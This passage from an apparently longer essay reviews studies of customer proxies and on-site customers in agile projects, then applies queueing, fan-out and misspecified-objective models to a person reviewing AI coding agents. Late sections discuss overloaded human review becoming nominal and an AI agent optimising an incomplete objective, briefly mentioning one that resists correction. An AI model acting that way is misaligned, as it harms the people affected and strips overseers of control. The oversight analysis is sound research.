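The clearest case of a proxy without authority comes from a major international bank. A project manager at a software supplier told Bass that the bank had client representatives on the project, but no stakeholder "makes any real decisions". One level of the bank's management reviewed projects every two weeks and another every four to six weeks. The project manager would have rated every project red, while the bank's reports showed them green or just turning amber. The representatives may have known exactly what the bank needed, but the supplier could not get firm answers about requirements and priorities, and anything the representatives said was provisional until someone more senior confirmed it.

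Other proxies have the authority but know the work only second-hand. A large computer company ran workshops to bring users and developers together. It sent systems analysts into the field to learn about the users, then invited the analysts to the workshops instead of the users. The development manager told Keil and Carmel that he or she could not remember ever dealing directly with an end user at the company, and thought that doing so would have changed the project's outcome. An analyst can repeat what users said during the visit, but has no first-hand answer to the new questions that a workshop is meant to raise.

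Developers at an Irish financial firm had the same trouble years later. Lohan, Conboy and Lang (2011), in *Examining Customer Focus in IT Project Management*, studied seven Scrum teams, three at this firm and four at a Norwegian oil and gas company, through 19 interviews and observation of team meetings. One developer in Ireland said the customer proxy was helpful but often replied hesitantly or promised to "come back to you when I find out". Because the proxy admitted to not knowing, the team lost only time. Five of the six team members interviewed at the Irish firm were unhappy with the promptness or quality of the requirements, though some blamed the people who had written the original requirements document.

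Incentives can distort a proxy's answers even when the proxy could find out the truth. At a company that made financial software, the marketing staff insisted they knew what customers needed and told the developers to take the requirements from them. When the development manager warned that the product would miss the programme's main objectives, the reply was "Then we'll change the objectives." The manager called the result "a dismal failure". This account gives only one side. The manager also suspected that the marketers didn't understand the product, so ignorance may have mattered as much as incentives.

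In a clearer case, a manufacturer of electrical products was closing shipping sites and moving the work to one distribution centre, which would cost some plants jobs. Management told the developers of the new system to consult only the supervisors, and told the supervisors not to let the workers know. The team held the kind of workshop that managers elsewhere rated most highly, but held it with supervisors who, however well they understood the job, could not ask the future users anything.

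Finally, a proxy's knowledge can go out of date. On another unsuccessful project in the same study, developers interviewed people who had moved from the field into staff positions, some of them three to five years earlier. Because they had done the real job, they would have seemed more credible than an analyst who had only visited. Similarly, if the clinic manager asked a former receptionist to judge the booking system, the receptionist could give a vivid, accurate account of a busy Monday morning from before patients could book online. Language models that play users have a similar problem because their training data stop at some date.

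Because the causes differ, the remedies do too. More visits to users would have helped the analysts and the former field staff, but would not have given the bank's representatives any power to decide, and the marketers had shown no interest in visiting users. A team that only tells its product owner to "get closer to the customer" may be addressing the wrong problem.

### Present customers who still miss what users need

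Replacing the proxy with a real customer does not guarantee fidelity. In *Usability assessment of an extreme programming project*, Jokela and Abrahamsson (2004) looked in a controlled XP project for activities that would help make its software usable. They found almost none, apart from some steps that could be considered implicit usability evaluations. The team had in effect left usability to the customer. They concluded in the paper's subtitle that close cooperation with the customer "does not equal to good usability".

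A customer can sit with the team every day, answer each question promptly and run every acceptance test, yet never watch a new user try to complete a task. Knowing what a system should do and noticing where people will get stuck in it are different skills. A customer who has seen a screen in ten demonstrations also no longer finds it confusing.

Jokela and Abrahamsson assessed the process of one project, so their study doesn't establish how often XP produces software that is hard to use. *Adding Interaction Design Agile Software Development* (2003), a practitioner's paper, describes one such product. With close customer collaboration, XP had quickly delivered high-quality software that should have fitted exactly, but its users still "ended up slogging through the system" to do their daily work. The paper proposes adding interaction design (planning how people will use a product to get something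 done) to the team's daily routine.

Real users can also mislead developers. A major airline wanted a new system for its ticket and gate agents, but the project team collected requirements only from agents who handled international flights. The team knew from the start that the system was also for domestic agents, a much larger group. In Keil and Carmel's classification, the international agents were surrogates, even though they would all use the software.

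### The case for proxies

A good analyst who had spent a week with each group of agents would probably have served the airline better than its panel of real users. Modern Analyst's *The Myth of the On-Site Customer* argues that most products have several classes of users with largely different needs, and that one person is unlikely to represent them all. It recommends a few "product champions", key users who each represent other users and work with business analysts. The idea came from a small software group at Kodak, where the writer considered it a great success.

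Somebody also has to reconcile users who disagree. A project manager at the Norwegian company told Lohan and colleagues that the team was not allowed to talk to customers directly because the product owner represented the whole business, while a single customer would speak for only one part of it. Two Scrum masters and three team members at the company complained that the product owner filtered what customers asked for, and thought that the product owner misunderstood some of it. Both sides could be right. A product owner who combines five departments' requests into one list has to leave some out, and developers can't easily tell whether a missing request was fairly considered and rejected or never considered at all.

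The most obvious advantage of a proxy is availability. The executives in Bass and Haxby's study had large organisations to run, so without an intermediary, questions would often have gone unanswered for weeks. Whether a quick answer from a proxy is better than a slow one from the customer depends on how often the proxy is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

Sometimes the real user knows too little to supply requirements. A hotel chain decided to run its worldwide conference for franchisees itself, after years of paying an outside firm to do it. The employee who would use the new conference system came to most of the meetings but could not say what it should do, because the previous year she had done whatever the outside consultant told her. The developers took their requirements from the consultant instead, and the finished system did not satisfy the customer. Keil and Carmel presented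 this as a warning about surrogates, but it is at least as much a warning about commissioning software for a job that nobody in the company has done yet. Asking the employee instead probably would not have saved the project, but giving her a small first version to try might have.

One team in the study by Lohan and colleagues combined a proxy with direct contact. The team was building a project management tool at the Irish firm, and a proxy group represented the project offices of 20 business units. Developers could ask knowledgeable customers directly to explain a requirement, but the proxy group set priorities with the team, and every change of scope had to go through the group. The group had worked with the customer for three or four years, so it started with a good understanding of the work. As the developers got to know the customer, they found direct contact more efficient.

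The researchers recommend this arrangement to other project managers, and it closely follows the division between deciding and passing on information. The clinic manager could copy it by letting the agent ask the receptionists how they handle a late cancellation, while keeping the decision on whether to change the policy. The manager would then have many fewer factual questions to answer. But the arrangement worked on one project, at a company the researchers had chosen partly because its customers were heavily involved. Receptionists with a full day's work may be no easier to reach than the manager.

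### How often a proxy and a customer would disagree

None of these researchers compared a proxy's decision with the customer's decision on the same question. Keil and Carmel counted links and collected managers' opinions of them. Bass described what product owners do, but did not check whether they did it as the client would have wanted. The developers who spoke to Lohan and colleagues could tell when a proxy was slow or vague, but had no independent way to know when a prompt, clear answer was wrong.

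*How Can Scrum Be Succesful?* (Oomen, De Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports a Dutch survey of 141 people, about a quarter of them business stakeholders. Of ten product owner competences, relationship management and user support were the main predictors of both team effectiveness and stakeholder satisfaction. The result is plausible, but the survey measured opinions, and a charming product owner could raise satisfaction without making better decisions. Stakeholders' ratings also can't reflect choices they never hear about.

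Measuring disagreement directly would not be very hard. A researcher could show twenty finished increments separately to a product owner and several users, and ask each person to accept or reject every one. Comparing the users with each other would matter as much as comparing them with the product owner. If two users disagree about four of the twenty increments, a product owner who disagrees with each of them about four is doing as well as a colleague would. If the users almost always agree with each other, four disagreements would be a much worse result. The researcher would also have to ask the users again after about a month of real use.

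Without figures like these, the known cases are a poor guide to how common proxy errors are. Most come from projects that a manager had already identified as unsuccessful, so proxies who consistently gave the right answers are unlikely to appear among them.

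## Project measurements and an experiment on customer contact

Few researchers have measured how much of a customer's time a team needs, or what the team loses when it gets less. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund's *The Relationship between Customer Collaboration and Software Project Overruns* cites a review of eight earlier studies on the accuracy of project estimates. Seven reported that people considered the customer's characteristics important, but none of the eight had examined the customer's influence directly.

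### A fifth of the customer's time

Koskela and Abrahamsson (2004), in *On-site customer in an XP project*, studied one project whose customer sat with the developers almost 100% of the time. Helping them took only 21% of his work effort, or a little over eight hours in a 40-hour week.

The project was small. Abrahamsson and Koskela's *Extreme programming*, a companion paper that probably describes the same project, reports a team of four software engineers. Korkala, in *Customer communication in distributed agile software development* (2015), says the team built an intranet application for internal use in eight weeks. He puts the team at five or six people and the customer's presence at 80%. The accounts differ slightly, but in both the customer was present far more than the team needed him.

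Customers in the interview studies reported working up to 80 hours a week. Koskela and Abrahamsson's customer was busy with the team's questions and tests for only about a day a week, but he had to be within reach nearly all the time. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the time a customer must be available from the time he is busy. Koskela and Abrahamsson's customer could presumably do other work at his desk between requests, but nothing that required him to be elsewhere, such as watching users at work.

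The 21% also covers only the help he gave the team. An internal application built in eight weeks probably had few departments to consult. On a larger project, a customer might spend the same eight hours with the programmers, another 20 getting departments to agree on what to tell them, and 35 on a regular job that nobody has reassigned. The programmers would see about an eighth of those 63 hours.

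Teams seem to notice customers' limited availability most. When Rumpe and Schröder surveyed XP projects on how strongly they used each of 12 practices, having an on-site customer scored poorly, mainly because customers were less available than the teams wanted.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Proposed eXScrum Model* (2012) describes a similar case. The client shared an office with the developers and was present over 80% of the time, but was involved for only 25% of it on average. This is weak support because the paper's text describes total effort as constant across the four releases, while its table gives 400 hours for the first and 200 for each of the others.

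Both percentages come from teams working at human speed. If the customer's work grows in proportion to the number of features, a team that builds five times as many would take up his whole week and leave no time for stakeholders. His work may grow more slowly, since one planning meeting can cover many features. But a person directing several agents could still quickly build enough to fill the customer's week.

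Availability may become a problem even sooner. The clinic manager might set aside eight hours a week for the booking system, but would find it much harder to spare five minutes whenever the agent stops to ask something.

### False confidence

Koskela and Abrahamsson also found that having the customer in the room can lead people to trust unfinished software more than they should. One likely reason is that developers treat the customer's presence as ongoing approval. If he walks past a screen and doesn't object, they may count it as accepted, even though he was thinking about something else. A customer who spends 21% of his time helping the team is in the room for most of the rest without judging anything.

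The customer may also lack a skill that the team assumes he has. Jokela and Abrahamsson found that an XP team had left usability to its customer, and they argued that such a team would be in trouble if an enlightened customer began to value usability. If they are right, the team's confidence depended on the customer not asking for usability, which the team had no method of providing.

A proxy can have the same effect. On one project Korkala studied, a development manager from the customer's organisation did almost all the requirements analysis. The team admitted that the analysis would have been much harder without him. But he did not talk to the customer every day, and Korkala and Abrahamsson warned that a person in this position can give a team false confidence and pass on distorted information.

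None of these studies measured how often this happens, and Koskela and Abrahamsson's finding comes from one project. That finding should still worry anyone who plans to supervise agents by watching them. If the clinic manager leaves the agent's window open all afternoon while doing the payroll, a log would record four hours of attendance, though the manager may not have tried anything out.

### Four projects with different amounts of contact

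Korkala's thesis reprints a study that Korkala, Abrahamsson and Kyllönen first published in 2006. The study compares four projects, each of which had five or six developers and ran for eight weeks in five iterations. All four used Mobile-D, an agile method that doesn't require a full-time customer. The researchers counted how many of each team's tasks were defect fixes.

| Project | Product | Contact with the customer | Share of tasks that fixed defects |
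|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Intranet application | One customer, on site about 80% of the time | 6.3% |
| Case 2 | Mobile application | Three customers in the same building, who attended the start and end of each iteration and were available in between | 9.4% |
| Case 3 | Mobile application | One customer in the same city, who attended the start and end of each iteration and otherwise used email | 24.7% |
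| Case 4 | Mobile application | One customer in another city, on site for the first two weeks and then reachable by email and telephone | 41.8% |

Advocates of the on-site customer would predict this order. In Cases 3 and 4, the share of repairs also grew throughout the project, which fits the idea that misunderstandings accumulate when nobody corrects them.

The percentages measure shares of tasks, not effort, and a task can be tiny. Only the Case 4 team kept usable records of repair times, which total 1,950 minutes, or about 32 hours, for the whole team over the entire project. The team cancelled all other planned features in its last release to concentrate on defects, yet it recorded just 80 minutes of repairs for that release. Either the team failed to log much of the repair work or there was very little of it. In both cases, we can't conclude that the team lost 40% of its effort to low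 contact.

The researchers also divided the Case 4 defects by cause. They attributed about 62% to poor communication with the customer, but this figure matches the share of repair time (1,210 of 1,950 minutes), not the share of defects. Most of that time went on features that did not work as the customer expected, and the rest on cosmetic details he disliked, such as colours and fonts. By definition, better contact would have prevented every defect in this category, so the 62% depends on how the researchers sorted the descriptions. For Case 1, they assumed that the developers had caused all of the defects.

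The correspondence between teams and customers tells us more than the percentages. All the teams had discussed requirements with their customers in person and had lively conversations over paper prototypes. After that, the teams in Cases 3 and 4 mostly sent status reports. A typical email in Case 3 listed a search feature and an order screen and marked each as done. The customer could not tell from such an email whether the search found the right orders, and never gave feedback on the reports. The team in Case 4 sent 46 reports. Three contained questions, and the customer answered only one.

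The customers did not mind this. The researchers had encouraged them to use something richer than email, but the customer in Case 3 replied, "Emails will do just fine, they are enough". An agent's closing summary could give the clinic manager the same misplaced satisfaction. This is at least easier to correct with an agent, because the manager can usually open the finished page and try it.

Case 2 suggests that a customer does not have to sit with the team all day. Its customers set the initial requirements and gave no feedback on the emailed reports, but a team member recalled that one of them was "almost always there in the room next to us". Because there were three customers, at least one could always attend the planned meetings. The team in Case 3 had only one customer and sometimes had to postpone a meeting because that customer could not come. The data for Case 2's first release are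 missing, which weakens the comparison.

If contact had no effect, the four projects would still fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The other differences between the projects are a bigger concern. Case 1 produced an intranet application, while the others produced software for mobile phones. Case 4 also involved a second development team, and the two teams were allowed to talk only through the customer, who had largely stopped communicating with the team in the study. The researchers considered this a severe obstacle. Some of the Case 4 defects may therefore have come from poor contact between developers.

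There is also a bias in the other direction. A team can fix a defect only after somebody notices it, and a customer who seldom looks at the software will notice fewer defects. The teams with little contact may therefore have delivered more unwanted behaviour than their task lists show.

Case 1 is also the project that Koskela and Abrahamsson studied, so the low defect share and the 21% are about the same customer and don't count as two separate successes for the practice.

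### Eighteen projects at one Norwegian company

In 2006, Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund interviewed the managers of 18 completed projects at a Norwegian software contractor with about 300 employees. The company chose the projects without knowing the research questions. Each manager stated how often the project team had communicated with its customer, and the researchers compared the answers with how far each project had exceeded its estimated hours.

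They calculated the overrun like this:

overrun = (actual hours − estimated hours) / the smaller of the two

A project estimated at 1,000 hours that takes 1,500 scores 0.5, or a 50% overrun, and one estimated at 1,500 hours that takes 1,000 scores −0.5. These two errors are the same size because the difference is divided by whichever is smaller, the estimated or the actual hours. If the researchers had always divided by the actual hours, the first project would have scored 0.33 and the second −0.5, so overruns would have looked smaller than they were.

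The 11 projects with daily contact had a mean overrun of 0.09 and a median of 0.19. The seven without it had a mean of 0.58 and a median of 0.35. The medians are much closer than the means because a few extreme projects cause much of the gap between the means. One project without daily contact took 4,268 hours against an estimate of 1,582, and another took 11,000 against 5,600. Three of the projects with daily contact finished below their estimates.

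The researchers used a test that compares the projects' ranks, so the two huge overruns could not dominate the result. It gave a p-value of 0.023, which means a difference this large would appear about 2% of the time if contact and overruns were unrelated. However, the figures for all 18 projects in the paper's appendix don't quite match the published averages. For the seven projects without daily contact, they give a mean of 0.55 and a median of 0.29. The same test on the appendix figures gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the difference is still there but looks less secure.

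Technical knowledge could explain some of it. The contractor knew the technology well on seven of the 11 projects with daily contact, but on only two of the other seven. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund acknowledged this problem without separating the two factors. The appendix makes a rough separation possible, with these mean overruns:

| Contractor's technical knowledge | Daily contact | Less than daily contact |
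|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.04 (7 projects) | 0.32 (2 projects) |
| OK | 0.30 (4 projects) | 0.74 (4 projects) |
| Bad | No projects | 0.26 (1 project) |

In both rows that allow a comparison, the projects with daily contact did better, so technical knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. But the top row has only two projects on one side, and the 0.74 depends on the two huge overruns. The other two projects in that group ran over by 8% and 22%, which is better than the average for projects with daily contact in the same row.

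A harder problem is that the customers chose how much contact to have. Customers who talk to a contractor every day may also have clearer aims, more staff time for the project or a better relationship with the developers. The researchers noted that frequent contact may result from trust rather than cause it, and that a customer may call more often when a project is going badly, which would make contact look less useful than it is.

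The study covered 18 projects and did not control which ones had daily customer contact. It gives a reason to suspect that contact helps, but no good estimate of how much a project would improve if someone persuaded a reluctant customer to call every day, because that customer might not have decided what they want.

Contact seemed to matter more than how capable the customer was. The managers rated their customers on collaboration, IT skills, decision-making and clarity of goals. The ten projects with better-rated customers had a mean overrun of 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. This is surprising because, in an earlier survey, 307 Norwegian software professionals saw competent customers who could make decisions as one of the most important reasons projects avoided overruns. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund suspected that people are too eager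 to blame customers when explaining an overrun in their own words. But most of the customers got favourable ratings, so the study can't show how a really incompetent customer affects overruns.

An overrun is also a poor measure of whether customers got what they wanted. The contractor charged by the hour for the project that took 4,268 hours, so the customer may have kept asking for more and been glad to get it. Another project could meet its estimate and deliver something nobody uses. Overruns are even less informative when an agent does the work, because extra hours of an agent's time usually cost much less than extra hours of a programmer's. The clinic manager would care more about how many evenings they spent correcting the booking page.

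### An experiment with thirteen teams

An experiment can avoid self-selected customers by assigning each team a kind of customer contact in advance. In one such experiment, 13 teams worked in parallel. Six had an on-site customer, and seven could reach their customer representative only by telephone or email. The experimenters concluded that an on-site customer substantially improved the quality of communication and the speed of production.

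The teams played an extended version of a game that lecturers had used to teach XP to computer science students. The original game lasts 89 minutes and has two releases, each with two increments. Teams compete for points by delivering correct "artifacts", which stand for pieces of software. Each artifact has a mathematical function similar to the Fibonacci sequence, and the players calculate its values by hand instead of writing a program.

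This makes the teams easy to compare, since a calculated value is either right or wrong. It also removes most of the difficulty of the customer's job, because a customer in such a game has no departments to reconcile and won't discover after a month of use that the function was a bad idea. The result is good evidence that a team gets information faster from a customer in the room, provided that the customer already has the information, but it is little evidence about fidelity.

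Another limitation is that the experiment varied the channel between customer and team, while customers on real projects are often hard to reach because they are doing something else. A busy customer can be slow to answer even from the next desk. Directing an agent is more like working with an attentive customer who can answer an email within a minute, since people usually type their instructions even when they are watching the agent work.

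Each side had only six or seven teams, so one or two unusually quick teams could also change the averages a good deal. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, particularly because the Finnish and Norwegian projects had results in the same direction.

Back, Hirkman and Milovanov (2004), in *Evaluating the XP customer model and design by contract*, tried an on-site customer in a real programming project over a summer. They reported that having the customer available improved communication and markedly reduced the number of "false features", presumably features that the customer had not wanted. Avoiding unwanted features is closer to the purpose of the customer's role than reducing defects or overruns. But the project also tried design by contract, in which programmers state precisely what each part of the code requires and guarantees, so the improvements may not all be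 due to the customer.

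## Models of a slow or imperfect judge

On a real project, a customer who answers late may also answer badly, and it is hard to tell which fault caused the damage. A model lets us change one while holding the other constant. Queueing theory and research on controlling robots offer simple models of a slow judge, and research on training AI offers models of a wrong one. Unless a source is named, the numbers in the examples below are made up to show how the quantities depend on each other, and are not estimates for any real clinic.

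### Feedback rate as a queue

Suppose the clinic manager can properly try out six increments an hour, or one every ten minutes. This is the review rate, μ. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of increments the agents finish in an hour. Utilisation is λ/μ, the share of the manager's time that reviewing takes up. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a finished increment to the manager's verdict is:

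mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the agents finish five increments an hour, the delay is 1/(6 − 5), or one hour, although each review takes only ten minutes on average. If they finish 5.7 an hour, the delay is 1/0.3, or 3.3 hours. The agents produce 14% more work but the delay more than triples, because the manager now has only three spare minutes an hour, instead of ten, to catch up after a busy spell.

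According to Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. The manager would therefore have an average of five increments waiting or under review in the first case, and 19 in the second. The law holds for almost any queue that doesn't keep growing, even if increments arrive irregularly and the manager reviews them in any order.

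The formula for the mean time assumes much more. It needs a single reviewer who never takes a break, increments that arrive independently of each other, and review times that vary widely. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

mean wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × mean review time

Here ρ is the utilisation, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. In the simplest model, c² is 1. If every review took exactly ten minutes, c² would be 0, and the wait at five increments an hour would fall from 50 minutes to 25. Agents that finish in batches would lengthen the wait again.

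Both formulas give long-run averages. At 5.7 increments an hour, the average delay in a queue that starts empty takes weeks of working time to settle at 3.3 hours. A manager who clears the backlog every Friday will usually see shorter delays than the formula predicts.

### When agents outpace the reviewer

At 12 increments an hour, the backlog grows by six every hour. After an eight-hour day, 48 increments are waiting, which would take another full day to review. Each new increment waits longer than the one before, so the mean time has no stable value.

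The manager can accept the growing backlog, halve the agents' output by making them wait, or keep up with them by spending five minutes on each increment instead of ten and missing more mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. It argues that oversight becomes nominal when an organisation keeps exceeding this limit, and cites evidence from patent offices. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

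Less thorough review seems the most likely outcome unless someone makes a rule against it, because everyone can see a backlog or an idle agent, while a missed mistake may stay hidden for months. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that as automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't, competitive pressure will lead firms to deploy unchecked work instead of slowing down.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a conscientious reviewer may check less under pressure. In their model, the reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that chance is above a threshold:

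threshold = θ / (κK)

K is the loss from a missed error, κ is how quickly careful reading finds errors, and θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue by each extra minute of reading. A busier queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which creates more work and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now passes a draft with a 30% chance of error without reading it.

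This result assumes the reviewer can judge risk at a glance and gives proper weight to the loss. The clinic manager may do neither. The manager feels the delay directly, but a patient who cannot book an appointment bears most of the loss, so the manager's threshold may be too high even in a quiet week.

A cap on unfinished work makes the agents wait deliberately. Suppose agents that would otherwise finish 12 increments an hour pause whenever a certain number are waiting for the manager or under review. Under the assumptions of the simplest queue, the results are:

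| Cap on unreviewed increments | Reviewed per hour | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5.6 | 24 minutes |
| 6 | 5.95 | 51 minutes |
| None | 6.0 | Keeps growing |

With a cap of three, the manager reviews 93% as many increments as with no cap, and the agents get answers in under half an hour. A larger cap mostly adds delay. The agents lose about half of their possible output with or without a cap, but without one the loss is less visible because the lost output is unreviewed work.

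*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum review load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper also proposes planting errors to test how many the reviewers catch. These tests matter because a maximum load does not stop the manager from skimming, and a falling queue could mean that the manager has either caught up or stopped reading.

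### Recent models of teams that use AI

Some recent models put these queues inside a whole software team. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) simulated a year of work by eight developers, with two reviewers in a weaker version of the team and four in a stronger one. AI cut the time to write a change by 40%, so each developer could produce 67% more changes. In the weaker team, AI-written changes were also 50% longer than human ones and took 30% longer to review than human changes of the same length. Because review time in the model grows a little more slowly than length, each AI-written change took about 73% longer to review than a human one. When AI wrote every change, the reviewers' workload therefore almost tripled.

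The two reviewers had no spare time left and could not keep up, so the mean wait for review rose from 2.8 hours to 72. The 72 hours partly reflects the length of the simulation, because an overloaded queue keeps growing until the run ends. When AI wrote three quarters of the changes, the time from writing code to releasing it fell by 13% in the stronger team but rose by 10% in the weaker one.

Alenezi points out that nobody has measured the AI parameters directly, and tests a wide range of values for them. The model also assumes that developers start a new change as soon as they finish the last. If a team instead spent the time saved talking to users, the number of changes and the queue would both grow less. The stronger team also had better tests and smaller changes, so its extra reviewers explain only part of its advantage.

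Human time also limits the number of agents in Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*. Herbold simulated teams under 432 combinations of assumptions and searched for the cheapest team in each. Every supervised agent uses some of a developer's hours, and a team is feasible only if:

agents per developer × monitoring hours per agent < developer's hours left after talking to colleagues

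If a developer has 30 hours a week and each agent needs four, at most seven agents are feasible. But seven leave only two hours for reviewing design proposals and helping agents that get stuck. When the developer falls behind on this work, Herbold's simulation counts the unfinished part as debt, which slows the agents down and makes them introduce more bugs.

Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams without agents, but at realistic development speeds the cheapest teams still spent more on developers than on agents. Review agents take no human time in this model, so they are one way around the limit, but they look for bugs rather than check whether the customer wants the feature. Herbold counts every completed feature as value, so the simulation has no customer who might reject a sound feature that nobody wanted. Alenezi's simulation has no such customer either, so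 both are more informative about code review than about acceptance.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model includes mistakes that escape review and create extra work later. In their main example, a person takes an hour to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later adds more than two hours of work on average. With AI, a task takes less time on average, 0.85 hours, but the times vary far more. This variation lengthens queues, so tasks wait longer with AI than without it when 0.76 or fewer tasks arrive each hour.

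At one task every two hours, the paper's formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. Adding the time spent on the task itself brings both to about 93 minutes. A few long repairs can cancel out the time that AI saves, but at any arrival rate in this example, using AI makes a task at most a minute or so slower from start to finish.

They also assume that AI leaves the number of incoming tasks unchanged. This assumption fits a complaints office, where customers decide how many complaints to send, better than it fits a person directing agents. People tend to ask for more increments when each one takes little time and money to produce.

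### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers who study robots have a measure for the number that one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can run, called fan-out, is then:

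fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a coding agent works usefully for 30 minutes and the manager then needs ten minutes to review the result and give the next instruction, the fan-out is 1 + 30/10, or four. Each agent's cycle takes 40 minutes, so four agents deliver six increments an hour, exactly as many as the manager can review. Fan-out is therefore the number of agents at which the manager's utilisation would reach 100%, and the manager can handle that many only if they take turns perfectly.

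Agents seldom finish at evenly spaced times. If working and reviewing times vary as in the simplest queueing model, the manager of four agents is busy only 79% of the time, because sometimes all four are working and there is nothing to review. At other times several finish together and have to wait, so an increment takes an average of 20 minutes to get through review instead of ten. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, likewise observe that the fan-out measure assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches between robots in sequence and there are no false alarms.

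Olsen and Goodrich also cautioned that interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing, and that some tasks have no use for more robots. They also noted that slowing a robot down can raise its fan-out, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, even though it gets no more done. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. Someone who writes a very detailed plan for a coding agent faces the same trade-off.

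Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure in practice the number of robots one person can direct. Their users sent simulated robots to search an area, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood thought this figure depended heavily on the task, so it is a poor guide to how many coding agents a person can direct.

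*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) suggests raising fan-out in military swarms by giving many robots the same command, which spreads the interaction time across them. This works less well for the clinic manager, who can start ten agents with a single instruction but still has to judge ten different results.

The main difficulty in applying fan-out to coding agents is measuring neglect time. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example stops when it reaches a tree, so the operator can see that it needs help. They noted that a robot can also look effective while it drives quickly into a dead end. A coding agent that has misunderstood the task routinely does the same, producing plausible work at full speed. An agent may run for five hours without stopping but have a neglect time of ten minutes, because it made its first wrong guess ten minutes in.

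### Work at risk

Little's law also shows how much an agent builds before anyone can correct it:

work at risk = build rate × feedback delay

If an agent builds 12 increments in an eight-hour day and keeps building while it waits a day for an answer, it has 12 increments at risk. If the answer takes ten minutes, only a quarter of an increment is at risk. A programmer who builds one increment a day and waits a day has one at risk. A delay that was tolerable on an XP project can therefore waste more work with an agent, even if the customer answers as quickly as before.

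This is an upper limit on how much work a wrong guess can spoil. The agent may have guessed correctly, and some of the 12 increments may have nothing to do with the question. A well-organised agent could work on unrelated tasks until the answer arrives, though in a new product many early decisions affect everything that follows.

Discarding an agent's work may waste little computing, but the manager has to review the replacement. If the manager sends back 30% of increments, and each new attempt fails equally often, an increment needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, reviews on average. A manager who can review six increments an hour could keep up with 4.5 new ones an hour if all were right the first time. With repeats, those 4.5 require about 6.4 reviews an hour, and the backlog grows without limit. Getting more increments right the first time can therefore relieve an overloaded manager even if the agents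 don't slow down.

### An objective that leaves something out

The judge in the models so far has been slow but usually right. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead models a person who values several attributes of the world but can tell an AI agent about only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The agent's objective includes only the attributes it was told about, and the agent keeps improving the world by that measure.

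Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100, which represents limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because well-being and diversity are harder to measure.

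Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system raises the first two at the expense of the others, the total first rises to 20, the highest possible, when all four scores are 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1, below where it started. The system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, so its score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

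Early gains do little harm because the neglected attributes are still plentiful. Later gains do more harm than good, but the harm falls on attributes the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this eventually happens with any fixed, incomplete objective if changing the world too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person's loss has no limit. Choosing better attributes for the objective can delay the loss but not prevent it.

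They then let the person return at regular intervals to change the objective or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently bad agent could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of a measured one. The safest choice would therefore be to switch it off immediately.

Regular correction does guarantee improvement under stricter conditions. The agent must not waste resources, so whatever it takes from one attribute must go to a measured one. At each visit, the person must choose the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. The agent must also not change the world too much between visits, which limits its speed multiplied by the interval, a quantity very close to work at risk. If the system in the example raises revenue and engagement by one unit each per hour, the designers have six hours before the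 total drops below its starting value. At ten times that speed, they have 36 minutes.

If the agent can also hold the omitted attributes constant during each step, regular correction can lead to the best possible outcome. This is hard in practice because nobody has a complete list of what the agent should leave alone.

The guarantee assumes that the person sees how the world has changed and knows what matters most now. A proxy with a blind spot could check in every ten minutes and renew the same bad objective each time. The guarantee also assumes that the person can still change the objective, so it doesn't cover an agent that resists correction.

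The model is too pessimistic about ordinary work in one respect. It describes an agent that never stops optimising, and it doesn't predict how soon the losses begin. An agent that builds a booking page in an afternoon and then stops may never optimise enough to cause them. An agent that adjusts the page every night to fill more appointments is much closer to the one in the model, and could eventually leave no slots for urgent cases.

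### Trying harder to please an imperfect judge

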